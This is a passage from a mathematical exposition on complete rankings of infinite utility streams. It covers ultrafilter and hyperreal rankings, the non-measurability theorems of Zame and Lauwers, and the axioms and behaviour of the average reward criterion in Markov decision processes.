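At every odd horizon, u leads by 1, and at every even horizon, v leads by 1. Every ultrafilter contains either the set of odd horizons, which makes u better, or the set of even ones, which makes v better. There are free ultrafilters of both kinds, and strong monotonicity and finite permutability give no reason to prefer one kind to the other.

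Fixed-step permutability does give a reason. Lauwers notes that the ranking satisfies this condition if, for every t, the multiples of t are decisive. The even horizons are then decisive, so v is better.

Making the multiples of every t decisive still leaves some pairs of streams unranked. Suppose one stream pays 1 in period 1 and 2 in periods 100, 10,000, 1,000,000 and so on, while another pays 2 in periods 10, 1,000, 100,000 and so on, with 0 in all other periods. The first stream leads by 1 at every horizon with an odd number of digits, and the second leads by 1 at every horizon with an even number. Every t has infinitely many multiples of both kinds, so the rule does not settle which stream is better. We could add another rule for this case, but a free ultrafilter has no explicit description, so no list of rules that we can write down will settle every case.

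These rankings also violate stationarity, whichever free ultrafilter we use, for the same reason as Jonsson's rule that compares running totals only at even dates. Putting a 0 in front of (1, 0, 1, 0, …) and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) moves the first stream's lead from the odd horizons to the even ones, and only one of these two sets of horizons is decisive.

### Sums in the hyperreal numbers

An ultrafilter ranking does have a scale, but it consists of *hyperreal numbers*, which extend the real numbers by adding infinitely large and infinitely small ones. Each infinite sequence of real numbers represents a hyperreal number, and two sequences represent the same number if they agree on a decisive set of positions. One hyperreal number is larger than another if its sequence is larger on a decisive set of positions. The sequence (5, 5, 5, …) represents the real number 5.

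The hyperreal sum of a stream is the sequence of its partial sums. For (1, 1, 1, …) this is (1, 2, 3, …), which exceeds every real number. If we call it ω, (2, 1, 1, …) has the sum ω + 1, and (2, 2, 2, …) has the sum 2ω. These sums order streams exactly as the ultrafilter does. They avoid the tie that results from scoring both (2, 1, 1, …) and (1, 1, 1, …) as infinity.

Basu and Mitra's theorem does not apply to a scale of hyperreal numbers. Their proof requires a rational number between any two different scores, and none lies between ω and ω + 1. The hyperreal numbers contain uncountably many intervals that do not overlap.

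However, the scale depends on the ultrafilter as much as the ranking does. For the streams that alternate in the lead, the sum of u minus the sum of v is the hyperreal number (1, −1, 1, −1, …), which equals 1 if the odd horizons are decisive and −1 if the even ones are.

The scale also distinguishes streams that many people would consider equally good. Lauwers compares (1, 0, 0, …) with (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …). Both have an ordinary sum of 1, but the partial sums of the second stream always stay below 1, so its hyperreal sum is 1 minus an infinitely small number, and it ranks lower. Lauwers regards this as a form of impatience. It disappears if one first checks whether the differences between two streams have an ordinary finite sum and, if they do, ranks the streams by that sum.

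### Zame's theorem on measurability

Szpilrajn's lemma and free ultrafilters both depend on non-constructive axioms. Fleurbaey and Michel conjectured that nobody can explicitly describe a complete ranking that satisfies finite permutability and weak Pareto without the axiom of choice or something similar.

Zame confirmed the conjecture for rewards between 0 and 1 by showing that every such ranking, viewed as the set of all pairs (u, v) in which u is at least as good as v, is non-measurable. A set is *measurable* if it has a well-defined length, area or probability. To find the probability of a complicated set, we approximate it with simpler sets from inside and from outside. If the best approximations from both sides have the same probability, the set is measurable.

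The proof is shortest for streams of 0s and 1s, where Zame assumes strong monotonicity. Suppose the ranking is measurable and a separate fair coin toss determines each entry of u and v. Then u has some probability of being strictly better, and by symmetry v has the same probability.

Under the Hewitt-Savage zero-one law, an event that depends on infinitely many coin tosses has probability 0 or 1 if rearranging finitely many tosses never affects it. Finite permutability makes "u is strictly better than v" such an event for any fixed v, so its probability is 0 or 1. This probability does not change if we rearrange finitely many entries of v, so applying the law to v shows that the overall probability that u is strictly better is also 0 or 1. It cannot be 1, because by symmetry v would then also be strictly better than u with probability 1. It is therefore 0, and two random streams are equally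 good with probability 1.

There must therefore be some stream w that, with probability 1, is exactly as good as a random stream. Changing the first entry of the random stream from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, gives a stream with the same probability distribution, so with probability 1 it too is as good as w, and the two streams are equally good. But they differ in exactly one entry, so by strong monotonicity one is strictly better. This contradiction means the ranking cannot be measurable.

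If rewards can be any number from 0 to 1, weak Pareto is enough. Zame considers streams that leave some room below 1 in every period, for instance those whose reward in each period n is at most 1 − 1/4ⁿ. A random stream meets this condition with probability about 0.69. Raising the reward in each period n by half of 1/4ⁿ makes such a stream strictly better by weak Pareto. Since almost every original stream is as good as w, almost every raised stream is better than w. But raising all the streams by the same amounts does not change their total probability, so a random stream is one of the raised streams with probability about 0.69. This contradicts the result that a random stream is as good as w with probability 1.

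### What follows from non-measurability

Mathematicians rarely need the full axiom of choice. Most of analysis and nearly all of formal economics require only the standard Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms of set theory and the axiom of *dependent choice*, which allows an infinite sequence of choices in which each may depend on the ones before. According to Zame, the most important economic uses of the full axiom may be in non-standard analysis, which includes the hyperreal numbers.

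In 1970, Robert Solovay constructed a model of set theory in which these weaker axioms are true and every set of real numbers is measurable. A non-measurable ranking of streams would produce a non-measurable set of real numbers. For streams of 0s and 1s, alternating the entries of u and v gives the binary digits of a single number, so a set of pairs of streams becomes a set of real numbers. No complete ranking in Solovay's model therefore satisfies both conditions, so the weaker axioms cannot prove that one exists.

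Even the full axiom of choice does not give us a ranking we could use. Zame shows that if a formula of set theory defines a ranking, nobody can prove from the standard axioms that this ranking is complete and satisfies both conditions. The theorem leaves open whether some formula does define such a ranking.

### The correction to Zame's article

Theorem 1 of Zame's article is false. According to the theorem, if a strict preference treats all finite rearrangements alike, the pairs of streams it does not strictly rank have outer measure 1, meaning that every measurable set containing all those pairs has probability 1. If this were true, a complete ranking would have to count almost all streams as equally good.

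Greinecker and Nielsen (2025), in *Strict Comparisons of Infinite Utility Streams*, give a counterexample that requires only a small change to Svensson's proof. They group each stream with its finite rearrangements and use the Suppes-Sen principle to order the groups. They then extend this order to a complete one in which no two groups tie, whereas Svensson's extension may introduce new ties. Two streams are therefore equally good only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other. Each stream has only countably many finite rearrangements, so a random v is one of them with probability 0. Almost every pair of streams is strictly ranked, and the ranking still satisfies strong monotonicity and finite permutability.

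The error concerns inner measure, the highest probability of any measurable set that fits inside a given set. Zame correctly shows that the set of pairs in which u is strictly better has inner measure 0, as does the set in which v is strictly better. He then infers that their union has inner measure 0, which does not follow for non-measurable sets. In the counterexample, neither set contains a measurable part with positive probability, but their union has probability 1.

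For measurable sets the inference is valid. Zame's other theorems stand because their proofs use the inference only after assuming, for contradiction, that the ranking is measurable. The coin-toss argument uses it in the same way. According to the correction to Zame, the strict preference in the counterexample has inner measure 0 and outer measure 1, which is as far from measurable as a set can be.

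Measurable preferences still strictly rank almost no pairs of streams. They include the explicit criteria that Zame lists, such as overtaking and comparing long-run averages. If the rewards in two streams are independent random draws from the same distribution, these criteria have probability 0 of ranking one stream strictly above the other.

### Lauwers's theorem on streams of 0s and 1s

Lauwers reaches a similar conclusion without using probability. He shows that any complete ranking of streams of 0s and 1s that satisfies finite permutability and Infinite Pareto yields a *non-Ramsey set*. His theorem is stronger than Zame's for these streams, because Infinite Pareto does not require a gain in a single period to raise a stream's rank, but Zame's is stronger for rewards between 0 and 1, because it needs only weak Pareto.

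The name comes from a theorem that Frank Ramsey published in 1928, the same year as his paper on saving. If every pair of natural numbers is coloured red or blue, there is always an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. The same holds for groups of any other fixed finite size, but it can fail when infinite sets of numbers are coloured. The collection of red sets is called a non-Ramsey set if every infinite set of numbers has both red and blue infinite subsets. The axiom of choice implies that such colourings exist, but Adrian Mathias proved in 1977 that Solovay's model contains none.

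Lauwers uses the ranking of streams to construct such a colouring. An infinite set of numbers such as {1, 3, 6, 10, 15, 21, 28, 36, …} divides the periods into blocks 1–2, 3–5, 6–9, 10–14 and so on. Let p be the stream with 1s in the odd-numbered blocks, and q the stream with 1s in the even-numbered blocks. Lauwers colours the set red if q is strictly better than p, and blue otherwise.

If the set is red, removing its smallest member makes it blue. The blocks now start at 3, so the new p is the old q, while the new q is the old p without the 1s in periods 1 and 2. The new p is therefore strictly better than the new q.

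Suppose instead that the set is blue because p is strictly better. If we remove 1, 10 and 15, the new q has 1s in periods 6 to 20, 28 to 35 and so on. Compared with the old p, it loses two 1s, in periods 1 and 2, and gains five, in periods 10 to 14, so by finite permutability and monotonicity it is at least as good. The new p is the old q without the 1s in periods 10 to 14, so it is no better than the old q. The new q is therefore strictly better than the new p, and the smaller set is red.

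If the set is instead blue because p and q are equally good, removing 6, 10, 28, 36 and so on (two members out of every four) transfers infinitely many 1s from p to q. By Infinite Pareto, the new q is strictly better, so the smaller set is again red.

Similar steps work for every infinite set, although the second case may require removing more members. So every infinite set has an infinite subset of the other colour, and the collection of red sets is non-Ramsey.

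Lauwers contrasts Svensson's ranking with Brouwer's theorem that every continuous function from a compact convex set to itself has a fixed point. A well-known proof of the theorem shows only that the point exists, but mathematicians later found algorithms to locate it. Nobody will find a constructive proof that Svensson's ranking exists.

### Later results

Fleurbaey and Michel's conjecture was about weak Pareto, whose consequences depend on the reward set. Dubey (2011), in *Fleurbaey-Michel conjecture on equitable weak Paretian social welfare order*, showed that if the reward set contains a copy of the integers, every complete ranking with weak Pareto and finite permutability is non-constructive. Otherwise, an explicit one exists. He and Mitra found the same dividing line for numerical functions, so under weak Pareto, giving up the numerical scale does not make an explicit ranking possible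 for any additional reward set. Dubey and Laguzzi extend the non-constructive result to almost weak Pareto.

*On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* studies the condition that a stream must rank higher if its rewards rise in a set of periods whose share of all periods tends to 1. A numerical function that satisfies both this condition and finite permutability exists exactly when there are finitely many reward levels. If every natural number is a possible reward, any complete ranking that satisfies both conditions yields a non-Ramsey set, even if the ranking has no numerical scale. Ranking streams by their smallest reward is not a counterexample because it fails the density-one condition: the smallest reward does not rise when every reward except the lowest goes up.

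Assuming that these rankings exist is also a stronger assumption than assuming that the sets used to show they are non-constructive exist. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020) proves that a non-measurable or non-Ramsey set can exist without a complete ranking that satisfies monotonicity and finite permutability, so the converses of Zame's and Lauwers's results fail. The existence of a free ultrafilter, however, does imply that such a ranking exists.

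The same line of work replaces measurability with the Baire property, which a set has if it differs from an open set only by a topologically negligible set. This makes the independence result more secure because it removes the need for an assumption in Solovay's model, that set theory is consistent with an inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that the standard axioms cannot prove it exists. Saharon Shelah's model, in which dependent choice holds and every set of real numbers has the Baire property, does not need this assumption. *Paretian social welfare relations and Baire property* (2020) shows that even Infinite Pareto is enough to produce a set without the property, for any reward set with at least two levels.

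Complete, finitely permutable rankings are still non-measurable if an aversion to inequality replaces monotonicity. Serafin (2024), in *On Strongly Equitable Social Welfare Orders Without the Axiom of Choice*, studies such rankings, under which a stream improves when a low reward rises and a high one falls, provided the low one stays below the high one. If such a ranking were measurable, almost all streams would again be equally good. But replacing (0, 0, 3, 3) with (0, 1, 2, 3) at the start of a stream always improves it, and with four equally likely reward levels both beginnings have positive probability. Serafin also proves that the existence of such a ranking does not imply that a free ultrafilter exists, so ultrafilters are not the only source of these rankings.

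### Does anyone need every pair ranked?

People who evaluate policies compare a few streams at a time, so they arguably do not need a complete ranking of all infinite streams. On a countable collection of streams, the difficulties disappear. One can list the unranked pairs and settle them one at a time with Szpilrajn's step, without the axiom of choice. One can also list the streams and give each a rational number that fits its rank among those listed before it, which provides a numerical scale. For the streams that stationary policies produce in a finite Markov decision process, an explicit criterion already ranks every pair.

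But restricting the rewards is not enough. Take a decision problem with one state and two actions, which pay 0 and 1. If the choice of action can depend on the date, the policies produce every stream of 0s and 1s. By Lauwers's theorem, no one can write down a complete ranking of these policies that satisfies finite permutability and Infinite Pareto. The agent can still choose easily, because always taking the action that pays 1 is better than every other policy by strong monotonicity. A decision requires only an option that no other option beats, and finding one may take very few of the comparisons in a complete ranking.

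The choice is harder when two such options remain and are unranked, like the streams whose lead switches back and forth with the number of digits in the horizon. A complete ranking would place one above the other or rank them equally. But an agent who used an ultrafilter to choose between them would have no better reason for the choice than one who tossed a coin.

Completeness does protect against inconsistent choices. An agent who picks arbitrarily whenever two streams are unranked might give up v for u, and later give up u for a stream that is strictly worse than v. The agent can avoid this without ranking all streams by recording each arbitrary choice as a ranking of that pair, adding whatever follows by transitivity, and respecting these rankings from then on. Szpilrajn's step guarantees that ranking a previously unranked pair never contradicts the earlier rankings.

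The missing rankings matter more in theoretical work. Zame applies his results to repeated games, where economists may want to model a perfectly patient player with preferences over all infinite streams of payoffs. They can assume that such a complete preference exists, but they cannot specify one and work out what the player would do.

Lauwers goes further and argues that normative questions should not be answered with non-constructive mathematics. In his view, only explicit criteria should count, and the gaps they leave result from an unbiased position. He concludes that Svensson's proof contributes almost nothing to the question of how to order streams. The proof is indeed worthless as advice on how to choose between policies, but it shows that completeness is consistent with strong monotonicity and finite permutability. This is not obvious, because Permutation Invariance and strong monotonicity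 together rule completeness out. Strong monotonicity and finite permutability therefore cannot be used to refute the belief that every two streams must be comparable, although no one who holds it will ever be able to say what all the comparisons are.

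## The average reward criterion

The average reward criterion compares streams by their long-run average reward per period. It satisfies finite permutability and, for streams that have an average, provides a numerical scale, but it violates strong monotonicity. Jonsson calls the criterion the most studied one for undiscounted Markov decision processes.

A stream's running average after T periods is its total so far divided by T. If the running averages converge, their limit is the stream's average, also called its Cesàro average. The running averages of (1, 0, 1, 0, …) are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, …, so its average is 1/2. Under the criterion, u is at least as good as v if the lower limit of the running averages of u − v is at least 0. When both streams have an average, this means that u's average is at least as high as v's.

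For the machine that can break down, "always repair" has an average of 1 and "never repair" an average of 0, so repairing is better by this criterion. In a finite Markov decision process, every stationary policy produces a stream with an average, because the stream is the sum of a periodic stream and one with a finite total. For example, the stream for "always repair", (2, 0.5, 1.25, 0.875, …), is the sum of (1, 1, 1, 1, …) and (1, −1/2, 1/4, −1/8, …). The second stream has a finite total of 2/3, so it does not affect the average over infinitely many periods.

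### Gains that leave the average unchanged

A gain of one million in period 1 adds one million divided by T to the running average after T periods. This addition is 1 after a million periods and 0.001 after a billion, and it tends to 0. So (1000001, 1, 1, …) and (1, 1, 1, …) both have a long-run average of 1, and the criterion ranks them as equally good, but strong monotonicity requires the first to be strictly better. Gains in any finite number of periods also leave the long-run average unchanged, however large the gains are.

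In an example from Jonsson, an agent first takes a reward of either 2 or c, and the rewards then alternate forever between 0 and 2. This gives a choice between the streams (2, 0, 2, 0, …) and (c, 2, 0, 2, …). Both have an average of 1 whatever c is, so taking 2 is optimal under this criterion even if c is a million.

A gain in every period may not raise the average if the gains shrink. The first million rewards of (1, 1/2, 1/3, …) add up to about 14.4, and the average of the whole stream is 0, the same as for (0, 0, 0, …). The criterion thus violates weak Pareto when rewards can be any number in [0, 1]. Li and Wakker (2024), in *A simple and general axiomatization of average utility maximization for infinite streams*, point out that weak Pareto holds if different rewards are always at least some fixed distance apart. With whole numbers, for example, a gain in every period raises the average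 by at least 1.

What remains is weak monotonicity, since raising rewards can never lower the average.

### Which rearrangements preserve averages

Finite permutability holds, because rearranging finitely many rewards leaves all later running totals unchanged.

The average reward criterion violates full permutability because reordering a stream can change its average. For example, (1, 0, 1, 0, …) has an average of 1/2. Moving its 1s from periods 1, 3, 5, 7, … to periods 1, 4, 7, 10, … and filling the other periods with its 0s gives (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, …), whose average is 1/3. Moving the 1s to periods 1, 4, 9, 16, … instead would lower the average to 0.

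The Lévy group, named after the French mathematician Paul Lévy, is a large group of infinite rearrangements that do preserve averages. In *Permutations preserving Cesàro mean, densities of natural numbers and uniform distribution*, Blümlinger and Obata (1991) define it as the rearrangements for which the share of the first N rewards moved past period N tends to 0 as N grows. Rearrangements that only swap neighbours belong to the group because they move at most one of the first N rewards past period N. The rearrangement that lowers the average from 1/2 to 1/3 does not belong, because it moves about a sixth of them past period N.

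Rearranging rewards within blocks does not change the long-run average if the ratio of each block's endpoint to the previous block's endpoint tends to 1. Blocks ending at the square numbers meet this condition, but blocks ending at the powers of 2 do not. If we split (1, 0, 1, 0, …) at the powers of 2 and move the 1s to the front of each block, the running average keeps swinging between 1/2 and 2/3.

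The Lévy group does not contain every rearrangement that preserves averages. Some rearrangements preserve every average, but reversing them turns some streams with an average into streams without one. The group is still large enough to identify the average up to a constant factor. Blümlinger and Obata consider continuous linear functions on the bounded streams that have an average. Linearity means, in particular, that the score of a sum of streams is the sum of their scores. If every rearrangement in the Lévy group leaves such a function's scores unchanged, the function is a constant multiple of the average.

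Finite permutability alone does not single out the average reward criterion. It allows infinitely many independent functions, including one that depends only on the long-run level of rewards in odd periods, and so scores (1, 0, 1, 0, …) as 1 and (0, 1, 0, 1, …) as 0.

The Lévy group also contains the rearrangement along the path … → 5 → 3 → 1 → 2 → 4 → 6 → …, because no reward moves by more than two periods. Strong monotonicity rules out indifference to any rearrangement with an infinite orbit, so it is incompatible with indifference to the whole Lévy group, even without a numerical scale.

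### Jonsson's remark and finite sequences

Several economists have found conditions that a preference satisfies exactly when it ranks streams by their averages. Jonsson cites four such works. He writes that their conditions of permutability and numerical representation are "incompatible with A1 in the no discounting case", where A1 is strong monotonicity, and refers to Basu and Mitra's theorem. This claim is not true of all four works, and where it is true, permutability alone conflicts with A1.

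The exception is Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2014), in *Average Utility Maximization*, who study finite sequences of any length. The outcomes in a sequence need not be numbers. The theorem supplies a utility function U and shows that a preference ranks sequences by their average utility exactly when it is complete and transitive and satisfies four further conditions:

- Symmetry: the order of the outcomes in a sequence does not matter.
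- Joint independence: if two sequences of the same length begin with the same outcome, replacing it in both with another outcome does not change their ranking.
- Replication equivalence: repeating a whole sequence leaves it equally good, so (3, 1) is as good as (3, 1, 3, 1). Ranking by totals violates this condition.
- The Archimedean axiom: enough repetitions of any advantage outweigh any given disadvantage.

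In a sequence of n outcomes, raising the utility of one outcome by 1 raises the average by 1/n. The average therefore satisfies strong monotonicity, along with full permutability, and it provides a numerical scale. Basu and Mitra's theorem does not apply because the sequences are finite, so Jonsson's remark is mistaken if he meant it to cover this work.

### Periodic streams and what lies beyond them

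Li and Wakker extend this result to infinite streams by repeating each finite sequence forever, so that (3, 1) becomes (3, 1, 3, 1, …). Replication equivalence then holds automatically, because (3, 1) and (3, 1, 3, 1) produce the same stream. They replace symmetry with indifference to reordering the repeated block, which is a limited form of fixed-step permutability.

The average reward criterion satisfies strong monotonicity among periodic streams. Suppose one stream repeats every 4 periods and another every 6, and the first is never lower and is higher at least once. It is then higher at least once in every 12 periods, so its average is higher. The comparisons that violate strong monotonicity involve streams such as (2, 1, 1, 1, …), which are not periodic.

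Periodic streams also make it possible to measure utility without assuming continuity. Let a good outcome have utility 1 and a bad one utility 0. If receiving a third outcome in every period is as good as repeatedly receiving the good one twice and then the bad one once, the third outcome has utility 2/3. Comparisons with longer repeating blocks can determine any utility as precisely as one likes.

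Li and Wakker's main theorem covers any collection of streams that includes all the periodic ones. Two additional conditions ensure that each stream has a finite average by excluding those whose running averages grow without limit or keep fluctuating. A condition on the preference itself, called p-denseness, allows u to be strictly better than v only if two periodic streams x and y fit between them, with x strictly better than y. For every large enough n, repeating the first n rewards of u forever must be better than x, and repeating the first n rewards of v forever must be worse than y.

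P-denseness is the condition that excludes strong monotonicity in larger collections. Suppose a collection contains both (2, 1, 1, …) and (1, 1, 1, …). Repeating the first n rewards of (2, 1, 1, …) gives a periodic stream with an average of 1 + 1/n. As n grows, this falls below the average of any periodic stream that is better than (1, 1, 1, …), so no periodic stream ranks between (2, 1, 1, …) and (1, 1, 1, …), and they must be equally good. To confirm that p-denseness doesn't follow from the other conditions, Li and Wakker take the ranking by averages and place one non-periodic stream strictly above all others with the same average. The altered ranking satisfies every condition except p-denseness.

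They also discuss a 1986 model by Harvey, which satisfies all their preference conditions except p-denseness and reconciles strong monotonicity with permutability. Harvey considered only streams that approach a status quo with utility 0 so quickly that their utilities have a finite total, and he ranked them by this total, which is a numerical scale. These streams all have an average of 0, so the total distinguishes between streams that the average ranks as equal. Basu and Mitra's theorem does not rule this out because its proof uses streams with infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, which Harvey's collection excludes. Whether strong monotonicity is compatible with the other conditions therefore depends on which streams the agent has to compare, as well as on the conditions themselves.

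### Characterizations with larger groups of rearrangements

According to Li and Wakker, Pivato's *A characterization of Cesàro average utility* (2022) was the first paper to characterize the average for infinite streams in general. His outcomes form a connected metric space, such as an interval of rewards, and his utility function is continuous. His streams are, roughly, those in which outcomes occur with definite long-run frequencies, together with the limits of such streams. His permutability condition covers the Lévy group, and therefore the infinite path through the odd and even periods. Permutability along that path is enough to contradict strong monotonicity.

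*Impartial utilitarianism on infinite utility streams* (2025) takes up a complaint by Pivato and Fleurbaey that both this theorem and Li and Wakker's apply to a rather restricted set of streams. The paper weakens the monotonicity requirement slightly to escape the impossibility theorems, then examines what its axioms imply for a larger set of streams.

Jonsson cites a 2018 work by Urmee Khan and Maxwell Stinchcombe, who restate its main results in *Intergenerational equity and sustainability* (2023). They consider all bounded streams of non-negative rewards. A set of periods is *null* if its share of the first n periods tends to 0 as n grows, and *substantial* if that share eventually stays above some positive number. Their monotonicity condition requires a stream u to be strictly better than a stream v if, for every continuous, strictly increasing function f, the running averages of f(u₁)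 − f(v₁), f(u₂) − f(v₂), … have a positive lower limit. Under preferences that satisfy this condition, gains in substantial sets of periods count, but gains in null sets do not.

Khan and Stinchcombe's permutability condition covers every rearrangement in which the distance a reward moves becomes negligible relative to its date. The path through the odd and even periods moves rewards by at most two periods, so the condition covers it, and strong monotonicity is again impossible, even for a ranking without a numerical scale.

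Their theorem describes a family of preferences that includes the average, but some members of this family still favour early periods. Khan and Stinchcombe show this by treating the infinite future as the limit of longer and longer finite ones. They let the discount factor rise towards 1 while the horizon grows even faster. With a factor of 0.99 and a horizon of 2,000 periods, for example, the first half of the periods receives more than 99.99 per cent of the weight. In the limit the early half has all the weight, although no single period has any. In the 2023 article they therefore add a stronger condition, which requires indifference to all rearrangements of the finite horizons, including swapping the early and late halves. Only equal weights for all periods meet this condition. The resulting rule averages the rewards, possibly after applying a concave function that gives more importance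 to low ones.

### Streams that have no average

The remaining characterization that Jonsson cites, *An Axiomatic Approach to Complete Patience and Time Invariance* (Marinacci, 1998), also deals with streams whose running averages do not converge. Let w consist of two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s, sixteen 0s, and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. The running average is 1/3 after 6 periods, about 0.71 after 14, and 1/3 again after 30. In the long run it swings between 1/3 and 2/3.

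The usual remedy is to score a stream by the lower limit of its running averages. This function is defined for every bounded stream, but it violates translation invariance. Both w and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, …) score 1/3. If we add to each the stream that has a 0 wherever w has a 1 and a 1 wherever w has a 0, the first sum is (1, 1, 1, …), which scores 1, while the second scores 2/3.

The pairwise definition that Jonsson uses does satisfy translation invariance, since it depends only on u − v. However, it does not rank w against (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, …), because the running average of their difference swings between −1/6 and 1/6. An explicit version of the criterion for all bounded streams therefore cannot be both complete and translation invariant.

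Marinacci sought a justification for the lower limit but arrived at other rules. He considers all bounded streams, with lotteries as outcomes, and assumes weak rather than strict monotonicity. He also assumes that mixing two equally good streams never makes the agent worse off. A theorem of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler implies that an agent who satisfies Marinacci's basic axioms scores each stream by its worst weighted average over some set of weightings of the periods. His further conditions determine which weightings belong to the set.

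*Time invariance* requires that dropping the first k rewards leave a stream equally good. This contradicts strong monotonicity, because dropping the first reward turns (1, 0, 0, …) into (0, 0, 0, …), which strong monotonicity ranks lower. If the set contains all weightings that a slightly stronger form of time invariance permits, a stream's score is its lowest average over any long stretch of periods, wherever the stretch begins. This score can differ from the average even when the average exists. Suppose every reward is 1, except that k zeros follow period k³, for each k. The zeros take up a vanishing share of the periods, so the average is 1. But the stream contains arbitrarily long runs of zeros, so its score is 0.

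Marinacci then adds full permutability, which he calls naive patience. This leads to valuing a stream by the lower limit of the rewards themselves. He rejects this rule and instead requires indifference only to rearrangements that preserve frequencies. Such rearrangements keep the long-run share of periods with a reward at or above any given level the same.

Up to a technical condition, this yields what Marinacci calls the *Polya index*. To calculate it, we average over only the last tenth of the periods up to T and find the lower limit as T grows. We then repeat this for the last hundredth, the last thousandth and so on, and take the limit. The index equals the average whenever a stream has one. For w it is 0, because at the end of each long run of zeros, the last tenth of the periods so far contains only zeros. The lower limit of the running averages was 1/3, so two reasonable extensions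 of the same criterion give w different values.

The Polya index of a stream is also the least upper bound of the averages of all streams that have an average and are nowhere higher than that stream. For w, any such stream must have an average of 0, because a positive average cannot persist through runs of zeros that double the time elapsed. Marinacci shows that the lower limit of running averages is also a worst case, over a smaller set of weightings, but he could not say which extra conditions would single it out. The rule economists most often use for such streams therefore still lacked a full justification.

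### Banach limits

A *Banach limit* gives every bounded stream a number and satisfies translation invariance too. It is linear, gives (1, 1, 1, …) the number 1, never gives a negative number to a stream of non-negative rewards, and does not change when the first reward is dropped. These conditions often determine a stream's number. For example, dropping the first reward turns (1, 0, 1, 0, …) into (0, 1, 0, 1, …), so both have the same number. Their sum is (1, 1, 1, …), so by linearity that number is 1/2.

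In *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting*, Dong-Xuan and Bich (2024) regard indifference to dropping the first reward as a sign of patience. They propose a rule for planners who are unsure whether to discount. The rule evaluates a stream with every discount factor below 1 and every Banach limit, adds a larger penalty to the results of less plausible evaluations, and takes the lowest total.

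But Banach limits do not always agree with the average or with one another. In the example with ever longer runs of zeros, the average is 1, but Marinacci's result implies that some Banach limit gives the stream 0. Requiring indifference to the whole Lévy group removes this disagreement. Blümlinger and Obata prove that some function on all bounded streams has this indifference. They also prove that if such a function is linear, non-negative and correctly scaled, it is a Banach limit and equals the average wherever the average exists.

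Their proof does not produce an explicit example. Khan and Stinchcombe construct similar functions with hyperreal numbers, by averaging a stream up to an infinitely large horizon and rounding the average to the nearest real number. For w, this value can be any number from 1/3 to 2/3, depending on the horizon and on the ultrafilter used to construct the hyperreal numbers. So we get a complete ranking with a numerical scale, but we cannot say where it places streams like w.

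### Charges and optimal policies

One can also express such evaluations as weights on sets of periods. A *charge* gives each set of periods a weight between 0 and 1. The set of all periods has weight 1, and the union of two sets that do not overlap has the sum of their weights. A charge is *diffuse* if every single period has weight 0. Every finite set then has weight 0, but infinite sets can have positive weight. A *frequency charge* is a diffuse charge that gives each set its long-run share of the periods whenever this share exists. For instance, it gives the set of odd periods weight 1/2.

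Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations*, evaluate a policy by the weighted average of its stream of expected rewards under a given diffuse charge. If all rewards are 0 or 1, this average is the weight of the set of periods with a reward of 1. Every diffuse charge satisfies finite permutability and provides a numerical scale, but violates strong monotonicity because a single period has no weight.

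They start from a theorem that Abraham Neyman published in 2023. It concerns diffuse charges that give each set of periods a weight between the lower and upper limits of its running share. In every finite Markov decision process, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal under all these charges. Any stationary policy that is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1 has this property. This is a strong argument for the average, because the charges may give different values to streams such as w, but an agent can find a policy that is optimal under all of them without choosing among them.

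Neyman's condition on the charges amounts to requiring that one stream be at least as good as another if its running total is never lower. Flesch and colleagues investigate what happens without this requirement. In their example, the agent chooses at every odd date either a reward of 1 now and 0 in the next period, or 0 now and 1 in the next.

The first example is a charge that gives a weight of 1/2 to periods 1, 5, 9, … and a weight of 1/2 to periods 4, 8, 12, …. An agent who alternates between the early and the late reward receives 1 in all of these periods and scores 1, the maximum. A stationary policy cannot alternate, and it scores 1/2 whether it always chooses the early reward, always chooses the late one, or randomizes between them with fixed probabilities. So an optimal policy exists, but no stationary policy is optimal.

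Flesch and colleagues then construct a charge under which no policy is optimal. Half of the weight is spread evenly over the odd periods. The other half lies entirely on the multiples of 2, entirely on the multiples of 4, and so on for every higher power of 2. This is possible because a charge need only be finitely additive, so each of these sets can have weight one half even though no period belongs to all of them.

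Suppose the agent takes the late reward only in periods divisible by 8, and otherwise takes the early one. The agent then earns the full 1/2 available from the even periods and gives up the reward in one of every four odd periods, for a total score of 7/8. Taking the late reward only in periods divisible by 1,024 raises the score to 1,023/1,024, but an agent who never takes it scores only 1/2. Scores can come arbitrarily close to 1, but no policy reaches 1, even with randomization.

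Finite permutability and a numerical scale therefore do not guarantee a best policy, even with only three states and two actions. The average avoids this problem because it weights sets of periods by how often they occur.

### How much a finite stretch should count

The average reward criterion can be defended on the grounds that it was made for processes that run for a very long time. If the owner always repairs the machine, the part of the stream that the average leaves out adds up to 2/3, which changes the reward per period by less than 0.001 over 1,000 periods. A production manager choosing a maintenance policy for a machine like this loses little by ignoring the omitted part.

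The criterion is also closely related to discounting. We can normalise a stream's discounted total by multiplying it by 1 minus the discount factor, so that the stream (1, 1, 1, …) always scores 1. Marinacci recalls a classic result by Georg Frobenius and John Littlewood that, for bounded streams, this score converges as the discount factor rises to 1 exactly when the stream has an average. The limit is then that average. So if two such streams have different averages, a sufficiently patient discounting agent ranks them by their averages.

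When applied to successive generations, the criterion protects later generations in cases where discounting may not. In the forest example, it ranks the sustainable plan above every plan that destroys the forest. Khan and Stinchcombe reach a similar result in models where the size and happiness of future populations are uncertain: only sustainable policies are optimal when present actions can irreversibly harm later generations. They cite Geir Asheim's estimate that there could be about 10 million future people for each person alive now. At that ratio, a gain confined to the present population would raise the average over everyone by only about a ten-millionth of its size.

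However, a ten-millionth is still more than zero, and the criterion treats it as zero. As Khan and Stinchcombe acknowledge, it is indifferent between a stream with rewards from 4 to 7 and the same stream preceded by any finite number of periods at 0 or at 9. They say that one can be very uncomfortable with this, especially as a member of one of the first generations. They reply that in a model with a continuum of people, a gain to a null set has never counted as an improvement, but this only describes how the model works. The sacrifice that worried Arrow at least benefited later generations, whereas this criterion also allows a planner to make the first million generations miserable for nobody's benefit. Those generations have a complaint, and it does not become weaker because others come after them.

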